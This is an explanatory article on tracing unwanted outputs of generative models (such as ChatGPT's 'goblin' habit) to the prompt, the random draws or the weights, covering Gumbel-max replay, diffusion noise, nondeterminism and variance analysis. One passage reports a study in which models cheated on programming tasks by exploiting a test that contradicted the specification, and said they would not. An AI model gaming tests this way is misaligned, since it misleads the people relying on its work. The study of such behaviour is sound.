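# Tracing unwanted outputs of generative models to the prompt, the random draws or the network

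## What a generated output depends on

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or robot movements after training on a large collection of examples. The same model usually gives a different result each time it receives the same request, because the software draws random numbers during generation. Some of these results are unwanted because they are offensive, false, copied from a training example or merely odd. Anyone who wants to prevent more of them has to work out what caused them, and investigators disagree about how to do that.

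Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT why a program keeps crashing, and the answer describes the fault as a little goblin in the code. There are three possible explanations. The prompt may have caused it, because the user had switched on a playful personality that adds its own instructions to every request. The random draws may have produced it by chance, and ten more answers to the same question would contain no goblins. Or perhaps the model does this for all sorts of users and questions because of something in its training. The repair depends on which explanation is right, and could mean editing the instructions, generating again or retraining.

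OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced many of the mentions to its "Nerdy" personality, which was set by a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. This suggests that the prompt had a strong effect, but a third of the mentions appeared without it, and during training mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without it. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher scores to answers with creature words, and the habit spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still produced more goblin mentions than its predecessor.

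So the prompt mattered and the training mattered, and neither finding settles whether the particular goblin in the crash answer needed the Nerdy prompt. Some notation helps to keep these questions apart:

$$y = f(c, u; w)$$

Here $y$ is the output. The conditioning, $c$, is everything the model receives before it generates. It may be a user's question together with the earlier conversation and the system prompt, a caption for an image, or a robot's camera picture. The sampling noise, $u$, is all the random draws made during generation. The weights, $w$, are the numbers in the network that are set by training. They come after the semicolon because they stay the same from one request to the next. The settings of the sampling procedure are part of $f$.

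Once $c$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed, the output is fully determined. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes a language model this way, with the random numbers as inputs alongside the words. Sander Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), objects to treating a nondeterministic system as a deterministic one. In practice, a single number, the seed, initialises the random number generator and so fixes all the draws, provided the computation is reproducible.

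Every output depends on the prompt, the random draws and the network's weights. Asking which of them caused an unwanted output therefore makes sense only as a comparison between that output and what the model would have produced if one of the three had been different.

### The random draws in text and in images

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write each step as

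$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

At step $i$, the network $f_D$ takes the prompt plus the text so far, $S_{i-1}$, and computes $D_i$, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler $f_T$ uses $D_i$ and a random value $U_i$ to choose one token, $T_i$, which joins the end of the text. All the weights are in $f_D$, and $U_i$ is the only source of randomness at each step, so the sampling noise of a whole answer is the list $U_1, U_2, \ldots$ with one entry per token.

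In the simplest sampler $U_i$ is a number between 0 and 1. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end and returns the token on whose stretch the number lands. (Gumbel-max sampling reaches the same probabilities by another route, adding a random amount to each token's log-probability and taking the largest.) Take the point where the crash answer names the fault, with invented figures and only three possible words:

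| Next word | Probability with the Nerdy prompt | Draws that give it | Probability without the prompt | Draws that give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quirk | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 to 0.64 |
| glitch | 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.64 to 0.99 |
| goblin | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 to 1 |

Two common settings change these stretches. Temperature, $\tau$, divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. With the Nerdy prompt, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the goblin's chance from 5% to about 0.5%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to about 14%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. At $p = 0.9$, "quirk" and "glitch" are enough, so no draw can give a goblin at this point. The chance of drawing a goblin therefore depends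 partly on settings that somebody chose.

A real answer involves hundreds of such draws, and each token affects the probabilities for the next, so one unusual word early on can alter everything after it. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, are also subject to randomness from their environment. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) gives the environment a noise term separate from the noise in the model's token draws. An investigator may be able to store the token draws but not the environment's noise.

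Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, begin with an array of pure random numbers, the starting noise $x_T$, and remove noise over $T$ steps until a picture $x_0$ remains. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current array, $\epsilon_w(x_t, t, c)$, and the sampler computes

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_w(x_t,t,c) + \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_w(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

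The first term contains $\hat{x}_0$, the current estimate of the finished picture. The preset number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the mixture of picture and noise at step $t$, and rises from near 0 at the start of generation to near 1 at the end. The middle term adds back some of the predicted noise. The last term adds fresh random noise, $z_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM), Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) used 1,000 steps and added fresh noise at every step except the last, so $u$ consisted of the starting noise and 999 further arrays of the same size. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) showed that the same trained network also works with $\sigma_t = 0$ at every step. Their deterministic sampler, DDIM, adds no fresh noise, so $u$ is just the starting noise. They also found that the same starting noise gives pictures with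 similar large-scale features whether the sampler takes few steps or many.

Suppose an image model receives the caption "a programmer at her desk" and adds a goblin in the corner. Under DDIM, an investigator can save the one array of random noise that sampling started from, reuse it with another caption, or alter it slightly. Under DDPM, the goblin might depend on any of a thousand arrays of noise, even with the same weights and caption.

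Most text-to-image systems also apply guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without conditioning, by randomly discarding the conditioning from some of the training examples. During generation the sampler runs the network both ways at each step and enlarges the difference:

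$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_w(x_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_w(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_w(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction, and at $s = 3$ it triples the prompt's contribution. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but makes them less varied. Changing the scale can therefore shift the balance between prompt and starting noise without changing the network's weights, so a diagnosis made at one scale may not hold at another. The noise can also partly replace the prompt's influence, since *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) reports that a few random starting arrays give high-quality images without guidance.

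### Interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each variable that depends on others has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. Variables whose values come from outside the causal model are exogenous. In the goblin case, the prompt and the random draws are exogenous, and the equations for $D_i$, $T_i$ and $S_i$ determine the other variables.

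The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable to a chosen value by overriding its usual equation while leaving the other equations unchanged. Removing the Nerdy prompt, or editing the prompt in any other way, is an intervention on $c$. An investigator can also intervene halfway through an answer by replacing the sampled "goblin" with "glitch" and letting the generation continue from there. Retraining intervenes on $w$, but imprecisely, since it can change a great many weights at once.

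All this leaves open whether the draws are kept or replaced. If the investigator removes the Nerdy prompt and generates a thousand answers with new noise, she learns how often goblins appear without it. A counterfactual is what one past output would have been with a different prompt $c'$ and the same draws, written $f(c', u; w)$ with the old $u$. Suppose the draw in the table was 0.97. It gives "goblin" with the Nerdy prompt and "glitch" without it, so this goblin would not have appeared without the prompt. A draw of 0.995 gives "goblin" either way.

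People who debug prompts often do neither of these things. They change the wording, generate once more, see no goblin and conclude that the wording was at fault. But if the goblin appears in 5% of answers, the old wording would also produce no goblin 95% of the time. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing the failures of AI agents, measured how easily the effect of rewording can be confused with random variation. GPT-6 Luna had to pick the step responsible for the failure in each of 62 failed runs. It picked the same step as before in 71% of cases when the researchers reworded its instructions and in 74% when they reran the original instructions, so rewording changed its answer only slightly more often than rerunning did.

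### One goblin and the rate of goblins

Why a particular answer contains a goblin is a different question from why answers contain goblins as often as they do. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, insist on separating these two kinds of question and illustrate them with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show general causation, meaning that the drug can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual cases the court examined. The court found that they had not shown general causation for the three lower doses. It was willing to consider it for the highest dose, but the women failed to establish causation in the individual cases. According to Dawid and Musio, a good experiment can answer the general question without counterfactuals, but the individual question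 requires them, and the data may not fully determine its answer.

The table shows how the answers can differ. The behaviour rate is the share of responses with a goblin when the same conditioning is sampled many times. The Nerdy prompt raises this rate from 1% to 5%, so it explains most of the rate, four of the five percentage points.

For a single goblin, the relevant quantity is the probability of necessity. *Causes of Effects* (2021) gives the epidemiologist's version, the probability that a case of disease would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. If 500 of 10,000 possible values of $u$ give a goblin with the prompt and 100 do without it, at most 100 values can be in both groups. At least 400 of the 500 goblins would therefore not have appeared without the prompt. This gives a lower bound of $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the ratio of the two rates. Here $RR$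 is 5, so the lower bound is 80%. The upper bound is 100%, because the two groups might not overlap.

Behaviour rates alone cannot narrow this range. With the words in the table's order, draws from 0.99 to 1 give a goblin under either prompt, so one goblin in five would have appeared anyway. If the sampler instead lists "goblin" between "quirk" and "glitch", the probabilities stay the same, but the draws that give a goblin run from 0.50 to 0.55 with the prompt and from 0.64 to 0.65 without it. No draw gives a goblin in both cases, so every goblin depended on the prompt.

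So the prompt can explain the rate of goblins without explaining the goblin in a particular output. Chance also plays a part. If we keep the Nerdy prompt and draw again, the goblin is gone 95 times in 100. Most of these goblins resulted from both the prompt and the draw, which makes it hard to assign each a percentage of the blame.

The same formula, applied to OpenAI's figures with their ratio of about 78, gives a lower bound of nearly 99% for goblins that appeared under the Nerdy prompt. I would not rely on that number, because the calculation counts mentions as if they were answers and uses data from ordinary traffic, where users who pick a Nerdy personality may ask the sort of question that tends to produce goblins anyway. The calculation also takes the trained weights as given. A goblin can depend equally on the Nerdy prompt and on the reward that made the network respond to such prompts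 with goblins.

People sometimes care about a single output, however rare such outputs are. In 2024 Google's Gemini told a Michigan student who wanted help with homework that he was a burden on society and should die. In a statement reported in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called the reply an example of the "non-sensical" responses that language models sometimes give and said it had acted to prevent similar outputs. Such measures aim to make these replies rarer, but it remained unclear whether anything in the student's conversation had triggered this one.

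Researchers study these questions in four ways. Some replay the random draws $u$ with a changed prompt and check whether the unwanted output still appears. Others generate many outputs for each prompt and compare how often the behaviour occurs, sometimes with a variance decomposition, which divides the variation among outputs into shares for the prompt, the noise and their interaction. In image and robot models, researchers can examine the starting noise and test whether particular arrays lead to the same fault under many prompts. Those with access to the weights can examine the network itself, for instance by activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run into another and seeing how the output changes.

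## Keeping the random draws and changing the prompt

If a goblin disappears after somebody removes the Nerdy prompt and generates again, either the new prompt or the new draws could have caused the change. Replay avoids this problem by running the new prompt with the old draws. The two outputs, $f(c, u; w)$ and $f(c', u; w)$, share the same draws and weights, so any difference between them must come from the prompt.

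Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the point with a model that generates an answer saying its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and generate the rest with new draws, the result is a thank-you to the user for asking. The same happens if we leave "blue" alone and use new draws, so we can't attribute the thank-you to the edit. If we change "blue" to "purple" but keep the old draws, the model generates a remark about lavender, which keeps the form of the original answer.

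To find out whether a particular goblin would have appeared without the Nerdy prompt, we need the original random draws and a rule for which token they select under the new probabilities.

### Gumbel-max sampling

The sampler in the goblin table laid the probabilities end to end, so which goblins survived a change of prompt depended on the order of the words. Gumbel-max sampling needs no order. It gives every token $t$ in the vocabulary its own random number $G_t$ and picks

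$$T = \arg\max_t \,(\log p_t + G_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability. The numbers $G_t$ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value no greater than $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. A computer can produce one as $G_t = -\log(-\log V_t)$, where $V_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

This procedure picks each token with exactly its own probability. To see why, set $E_t = -\log V_t$, which makes $E_t$ a random waiting time with an average of 1. The score of token $t$ is then $-\log(E_t/p_t)$, so the highest score belongs to the token with the shortest wait, $E_t/p_t$. An unlikely token usually waits longer: one with a probability of 0.01 waits 100 units on average. The probability that token $t$ finishes first is

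$$\int_0^\infty p_t e^{-p_t s} \prod_{j \neq t} e^{-p_j s}\, ds = p_t \int_0^\infty e^{-s}\, ds = p_t$$

The factor $p_t e^{-p_t s}$ is the density for token $t$ finishing at time $s$, and the product is the probability that no other token has finished by then. The exponents add up to $-s$ because the probabilities add up to 1.

A token can be chosen because the prompt makes it likely or because its random draw $G_t$ happens to be large. Changing only the prompt changes the probabilities and leaves every $G_t$ the same.

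### Inferring the noise from the text

To generate a counterfactual, we infer the noise from the text the model produced, change the prompt or the weights, and generate again with the inferred noise. We have to infer the noise because usually nobody has saved it, and many different values would have produced the same text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) therefore draw one set of values at random from all those that fit, a method they call hindsight Gumbel sampling.

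Suppose the model chose token A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4. The algorithm first draws A's score, say 0.50, from a standard Gumbel distribution, because the top score follows that distribution whichever token is chosen. It then draws B's score, say −0.20, from B's own distribution, cut off at 0.50 because B's score must be below A's. Subtracting each token's log-probability from its score leaves the noise, which is 1.01 for A and 0.72 for B.

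Suppose the changed prompt gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. Adding the same noise to the new log-probabilities gives A a score of 0.09 and B a score of 0.21, so the model would have produced B instead of A. Changing the prompt lowered A's score by about 0.41 and raised B's by the same amount, so A still wins only if it originally led by more than 0.81.

How often does that happen? The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^x)$. Under the old prompt A wins when $G_A - G_B$ exceeds $\log(0.4/0.6)$, which has a probability of 0.6. Under the new prompt the difference must exceed $\log(0.6/0.4)$, which has a probability of 0.4. All the noise that gives A under the new prompt also gives A under the old one, so the probability that an observed A survives is

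$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

With a fresh draw under the changed prompt, A would appear only 40% of the time. Replay gives a higher figure because A's selection in the original run is evidence that its noise was large, and replay reuses that noise. A tester who changes the prompt and draws afresh will see A disappear 60% of the time, but A would disappear 40% of the time even if the tester redrew under the original prompt. Under replay, A disappears in a third of cases, all of them caused by the change of prompt.

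For a whole text, the algorithm repeats this at every position and for every token in the vocabulary. If the new text is longer than the original, the algorithm uses fresh noise for the extra tokens. Running the algorithm twice on the same text can give two different counterfactuals, because the observed words do not fully determine the noise.

### Counterfactual stability

Suppose the model had chosen B in the example. The new prompt raises B's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers A's, so it would be odd if B now gave way to A. Counterfactual stability rules this out. If the model chose $t$ with the old probabilities $p$, replay with the new probabilities $p'$ cannot give another token $k$ when

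$$\frac{p'_t}{p_t} \geq \frac{p'_k}{p_k}$$

Changing the prompt can replace the sampled token $t$ with another token $k$ only if it multiplies the probability of $k$ by a larger factor than that of $t$. Gumbel-max sampling has this property because $t$ began with a higher score than $k$, and unless the factor for $k$ is larger, the change of prompt adds at least as much to the score of $t$ as to the score of $k$.

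In the goblin table, removing the Nerdy prompt multiplies the probability of "quirk" by 1.28, of "glitch" by 0.78 and of "goblin" by 0.2. An output of "quirk" must therefore stay the same, and "glitch" may change to "quirk" but never to "goblin". The end-to-end sampler can break this rule. When it lists "goblin" between the other two words, a draw of 0.645 gives "glitch" with the Nerdy prompt and "goblin" without it, so removing an instruction that encourages goblins appears to cause one.

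Stability also determines how many goblins needed the Nerdy prompt. Adding the prompt multiplies the probability of "goblin" by five and that of every other word by less, so any noise that produces a goblin without the prompt also produces one with it. One in five of the goblins produced with the prompt would therefore have appeared without it, and the other 80% would not. The behaviour rates alone are consistent with any share from 80% to 100%, so at this single word Gumbel-max replay attributes as few goblins to the prompt as the rates allow. This result depends on the choice of sampler, and Beckers rejects the deterministic view behind it altogether.

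### Replaying stored noise

Chatzi and colleagues avoid having to infer the noise by recording it as the model generates text. Storing a Gumbel number for every vocabulary token at every position would take a lot of memory, so they store the state of the random number generator at each position and recompute the numbers when needed. With the noise stored, each changed prompt has one counterfactual output for that sampler, and the program can compute it exactly.

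Reusing the seed is not enough when the edit comes in the middle of an answer. If the software resumes after the twentieth token and restarts the generator from the same seed, the twenty-first token receives the draw that originally produced the first token. Restoring the generator's stored state instead keeps each draw at its original position.

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island, loses its treasure and sails away in sorrow. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The wording diverged after a few tokens when they used fresh draws, but with the original draws it stayed the same until the captain sighted the island. Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. Since the draws were the same, the change of name must have led to the happy ending in this run, though it may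 not make happy endings more common in general.

To test the method more widely, they had Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations. In each answer they replaced one token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, then regenerated everything after the replacement. Replay gave text closer to the original than fresh draws did, for both models and across a range of sampling settings. This held even under top-p sampling, which can break counterfactual stability because a token may drop out of the set of permitted choices.

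A further experiment tested for bias in invented census records. Llama generated records for 114 people with an income, and the men and women had the same median income. The researchers then switched each person's sex and replayed the random draws for the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The effect remained when the researchers also held fixed everything listed between sex and income. Fresh samples with the sex switched could also have revealed an average effect, but replaying the draws shows how each record changes.

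These experiments also suggest that replay is most informative about the first place where the two answers differ, because the noise is stored by position in the text. If the new prompt adds one word near the beginning of the answer, every later word is drawn with the noise originally used for the word after it. Suppose "goblin" was the fortieth word of the original answer and the two answers first differ at the fifth. The replayed answer may well contain no goblin. The prompt did cause that difference, but only by changing the earlier text, after which the old draws have little to do with the old words.

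### Editing the model instead of the prompt

The same three steps work when the weights change. Ravfogel and colleagues used them to check whether narrow edits to a model have side effects. MEMIT, an editing method, changes a single fact by altering a small part of the network. They used it to make GPT2-XL, an older language model, place the Louvre in Rome and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand. They also tested steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards honesty or another gender, and instruction tuning, which retrains a model to follow requests.

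Editing a model's information about where the Louvre is should not change what it writes about a moth. To check for such side effects, the researchers had the original model continue, for each edit, the first five words of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise behind each continuation and reused it in the edited model. In the unedited model, this noise would reproduce the original text exactly, so any difference comes from the edit.

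Even the MEMIT edits, which were the most precise, changed the text by 10 to 15%, measured as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions relative to length. After instruction tuning, the model described one man as a politician instead of a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but he was an academic. The edits therefore affected much more than their targets, though the percentages probably overstate how much of the model changed, because one different token can change all the text after it, and edit distance counts every one of those changes.

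The edit also worked less reliably than intended. Among counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% is not the edited model's usual error rate, because the researchers selected sentences that already said "Paris", and the inferred noise favours that word. When the city did change, other details often changed too. In one example, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

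### When the same words mean something else

Token-level replay keeps the random draws the same but can change the kind of action the model chooses. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Replay favours the token "2" because it was chosen before, which would make a cautious agent act recklessly. If the second scene has more options than the first, there is no noise to replay for the extra ones.

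Their alternative links the original choice to the counterfactual through a description of the action, such as "cautious". A classifier or a second language model assigns the description. The method then infers the noise from the description instead of the token, works out which description to expect in the new scene, and favours actions that match it. This method needs only samples from the model, whereas token-level inference needs the model's internal scores.

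One test used 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL and steered the model to change the subject's gender. The most probable profession changed in 40% of cases under token-level replay and in 4% under the abstract method. Another test replaced the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments. The emotion of the continuation changed in 32% of cases under token-level replay and in 2% under the abstract method.

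The low figures show that the method preserves what its users tell it to preserve, not that the token-level results were mistaken. If changing the subject's gender really makes GPT2-XL generate a different profession, an investigator looking for bias wants to see that, and a method that holds the profession fixed will hide it. The abstract method suits questions about what sort of thing an agent would have done, but it removes part of the evidence for why this sampler produced these words, because it bypasses by design the process that generated the tokens.

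Using replay to write new text involves a related trade-off. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) wanted to show pupils improved versions of their own work. They treat a pupil's text as if a language model had written it, infer the noise that would have produced it, change the prompt to request a higher or lower score, and replay the noise at reduced strength. They multiplied the noise by 0.1 for summaries and by 0.05 for essays, so it only mildly pulls the new text towards the original wording, and the result is no longer a strict counterfactual.

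With the same trained model, adding the noise raised the similarity of the rewritten essays to the originals from 0.224 to 0.477, where 1 means identical. Agreement with the requested score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.608 to 0.404. On the summaries both changes were small. Four teachers compared the rewritten summaries with those from a model simply told to make minimal edits. They judged the noise-based versions more similar in 62% of the cases where they saw a difference, but found them no more useful overall.

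This application differs from diagnosing faults, but it shows how inferred noise can mislead. McNichols and colleagues found that the noise worked much better as a control after they trained the model on pupils' writing. Before that, the model gave such writing a low probability, and the inferred noise mostly reflected this mismatch. An investigator who uses the wrong system prompt or model version has the same problem, because the inferred noise will make up for whatever the assumed prompt and model fail to explain.

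### When the same seed gives a different output

Replay also requires the computation to produce the same output each time it runs on the same inputs. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in six image models, keeping the prompt and the seed fixed. They generated each image alone and then in a batch of requests that a graphics processor handles together. They also varied the number format and the processor.

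Repeating a run exactly gave an identical image every time, but running the same request in a batch usually changed the image. The table gives results from the runs with 100 prompts. Most of these runs used batches of eight. Structural similarity measures how alike two images are, and a score of 1 means no difference. The 8-bit format stores numbers less precisely than the 16-bit one.

| Model | How it forms an image | Number format | Batched images identical to single ones | Mean structural similarity |
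|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | diffusion | 16-bit | all | 1.000 |
| HiDream-O1 | diffusion | 8-bit floating-point | none | 0.686 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | diffusion | 16-bit | none | 0.999 |
| SDXL | diffusion | 16-bit | none | 0.876 |
| Emu3.5 | token by token | 16-bit | none | 0.598 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | token by token, sampled | 16-bit | none | 0.400 |

Most of the changed images were as good as the originals. Some were worse, including a scoreboard from Qwen-Image-2.1 that had the right digits when generated alone but corrupted digits when generated in a batch. Going from a single image to a batch of eight had a far larger effect than any further increase in batch size. Changing the processor also altered every Janus-Pro-7B image. The average effects may be smaller for ordinary captions, because many of the prompts asked for fine stripes and grids, which were chosen to make small numerical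 changes visible.

The likely explanation is rounding. If a computer that keeps four significant digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds down both times. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,001. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch changes. In a model that writes token by token, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and that token then affects everything after it. Conde and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why the token-by-token models changed most.

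Language models have the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examines greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so uses no random draws. The results still varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Reasoning models varied more than others, and 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. They explain that individual calculations often repeat exactly for inputs of a given shape, but a busy server places the same request in different batches at different times.

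This could mislead an investigator who takes the original answer from a busy server and replays the changed prompt on an idle machine. The goblin might disappear because of the rounding, and the investigator would wrongly attribute this to the changed prompt. The investigator can check for this by first replaying the original prompt under the same conditions as the changed one. If the original answer does not come back word for word, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prompt.

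People who run a model themselves can meet these conditions. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, accepts a seed, and Conde and colleagues note that it now also offers calculations whose results do not depend on the batch. They know of no equivalent that anyone has evaluated for image models, so it is safer to generate images one at a time on the same processor, even when the starting noise is fixed. *DiFR* (2025) has a provider and an outside checker share the seed for their Gumbel noise, so that any disagreement between their scores comes from the numerical calculation. The checker can then examine these disagreements for signs that the provider is not running the model it claims to.

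Users of a hosted chatbot usually cannot choose the batch, see the full system prompt or obtain a score for every token in the vocabulary. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), providers may also replace the model behind a name without notice. OpenAI has offered developers a seed setting and a fingerprint that helps them track such changes, but has warned that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs. For the goblin in the crash answer, only the company could carry out the replay with any confidence, and only if it had kept the necessary records.

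## Comparing how often the behaviour occurs

People who cannot replay the crash answer can still ask the same question 300 times with the Nerdy prompt and 300 times without it, and count how often goblins appear in each set. This requires no stored noise or token scores, and it works whether the model uses Gumbel-max or end-to-end sampling.

A company that wants fewer goblins has good reason to prefer these counts to replay. It can't control the random draws its users get, but it can change the prompt, the sampler settings or the weights. Any of these changes may remove some goblins and create others, so the company needs to know whether there are fewer overall. It can also use the rate to estimate how much harm the model will do. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations and has 100 million conversations, about 100 people will receive one.

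Many studies of prompts generate one output per prompt and treat it as typical. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology, where researchers treat a random sample as if it were a fixed condition. Someone who rewords a prompt, generates one output and credits any change to the new wording makes the same mistake.

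Asking a model what it would do cannot replace counting what it does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) put dilemmas to several models and then gave them programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 programming episodes. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut twice in the dilemmas and cheated in all 120 episodes. Across 21 combinations of model and pressure, stated willingness to cheat had almost no correlation with actual cheating. The count also depends on how cheating is defined. In 70 of its 83 cases, Kimi openly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test, which some people would hesitate to call cheating.

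### Dividing up the variance

Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer contains a goblin and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(c)$ be the behaviour rate under prompt $c$. If the prompt varies from one request to the next, the law of total variance splits the variation in $Y$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_c\big(p(c)\big) + \mathbb{E}_c\big[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\big]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}_c(p(c))$ measures how much the rate differs between prompts. The other term is the average variance within a prompt, which comes from the random draws.

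Suppose half of all requests use the Nerdy prompt and 5% of their answers mention goblins, compared with 1% for the other half. The variance between prompts is 0.0004 and the variance within prompts is 0.0287, so the prompt accounts for only 1.4% of the total, even though it multiplies the rate by five. Goblins are rare under either prompt, so even when we know the prompt we can hardly predict which answers will mention one. A small share of the variance therefore doesn't imply a small effect on the rate. The share also depends on how often people use each prompt. If 2.5% of requests use Nerdy, as in OpenAI's figures, its share falls to 0.4%, although the prompt still multiplies the rate by five.

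A crossed design, which runs every chosen prompt with every chosen noise value, can divide the variance further. Each result in the grid is a sum of four terms:

$$f(c,u) = \mu + a(c) + b(u) + g(c,u)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid. The prompt effect $a(c)$ is the difference between the average for prompt $c$ and $\mu$, and the noise effect $b(u)$ is the same for noise value $u$. The interaction $g(c,u)$ is whatever remains. When every prompt meets every noise value equally often, the variances add up:

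$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

Repeated sampling with fresh noise measures only the within-prompt variance, which is the sum of $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(g)$. An investigator has to reuse the same noise with different prompts to separate the two terms.

The interaction can be everything. Suppose prompt A fails only on noise 1 and prompt B fails only on noise 2:

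| | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | fails | works | 50% |
| Prompt B | works | fails | 50% |
| Failure rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every row and column has the same average, so $a$ and $b$ are zero throughout. Each cell differs from the average by one half, so the variance is one quarter, and all of it comes from the interaction.

If we replay prompt A's failure with prompt B, the failure disappears, so that failure did depend on the prompt. But the failure rate is the same for both prompts, so a developer who replaced A with B for everybody would have just as many failures as before. A developer who could also choose the noise would avoid all failures by pairing A with noise 2 and B with noise 1.

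### What a seed effect means

Choosing the noise is practical with an image model. Under DDIM, each noise value in the grid is one starting array, and each number in the array corresponds to a particular position in the image. If array 12 produces a stray object in the lower left corner under fifty different captions, its average failure rate will be high, and an investigator can discard the array.

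A language model's seed fixes a list of draws, one for each position in the text. Under seed 12, the fortieth draw might produce "goblin" in the crash answer and choose between "butter" and "oil" in a recipe. The fortieth words of different answers have no particular connection, so a seed's effects tend to cancel out over many prompts. The noise effect $b$ will therefore be close to zero even if the draws matter, because nearly all the variance they cause will appear as interaction.

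Very short answers are an exception. If every prompt asks for yes or no and the sampler always lists "no" last, a draw close to 1 gives "no" under most prompts. This is a real seed effect, but it reflects only the order in which the sampler lists the words, not the content of the questions. For longer texts, researchers usually do not divide the within-prompt variance and treat each output as a new random draw.

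### How many outputs are enough

Suppose a prompt fails in six of ten outputs, and after an edit it fails in four of ten. This is weak evidence that the edit helped, because if we shuffle the ten failures at random among the twenty outputs, the two groups differ by at least this much about two times in three. If the failures instead fall from 180 in 300 to 120 in 300, the rates are the same, but shuffling produces a difference this large only once or twice in a million tries. The 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate runs from a fall of 63 percentage points to a rise of 23 in the smaller experiment, and from a fall of 28 points to a fall of 12 in the larger one.

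The number of outputs needed for each prompt is approximately

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

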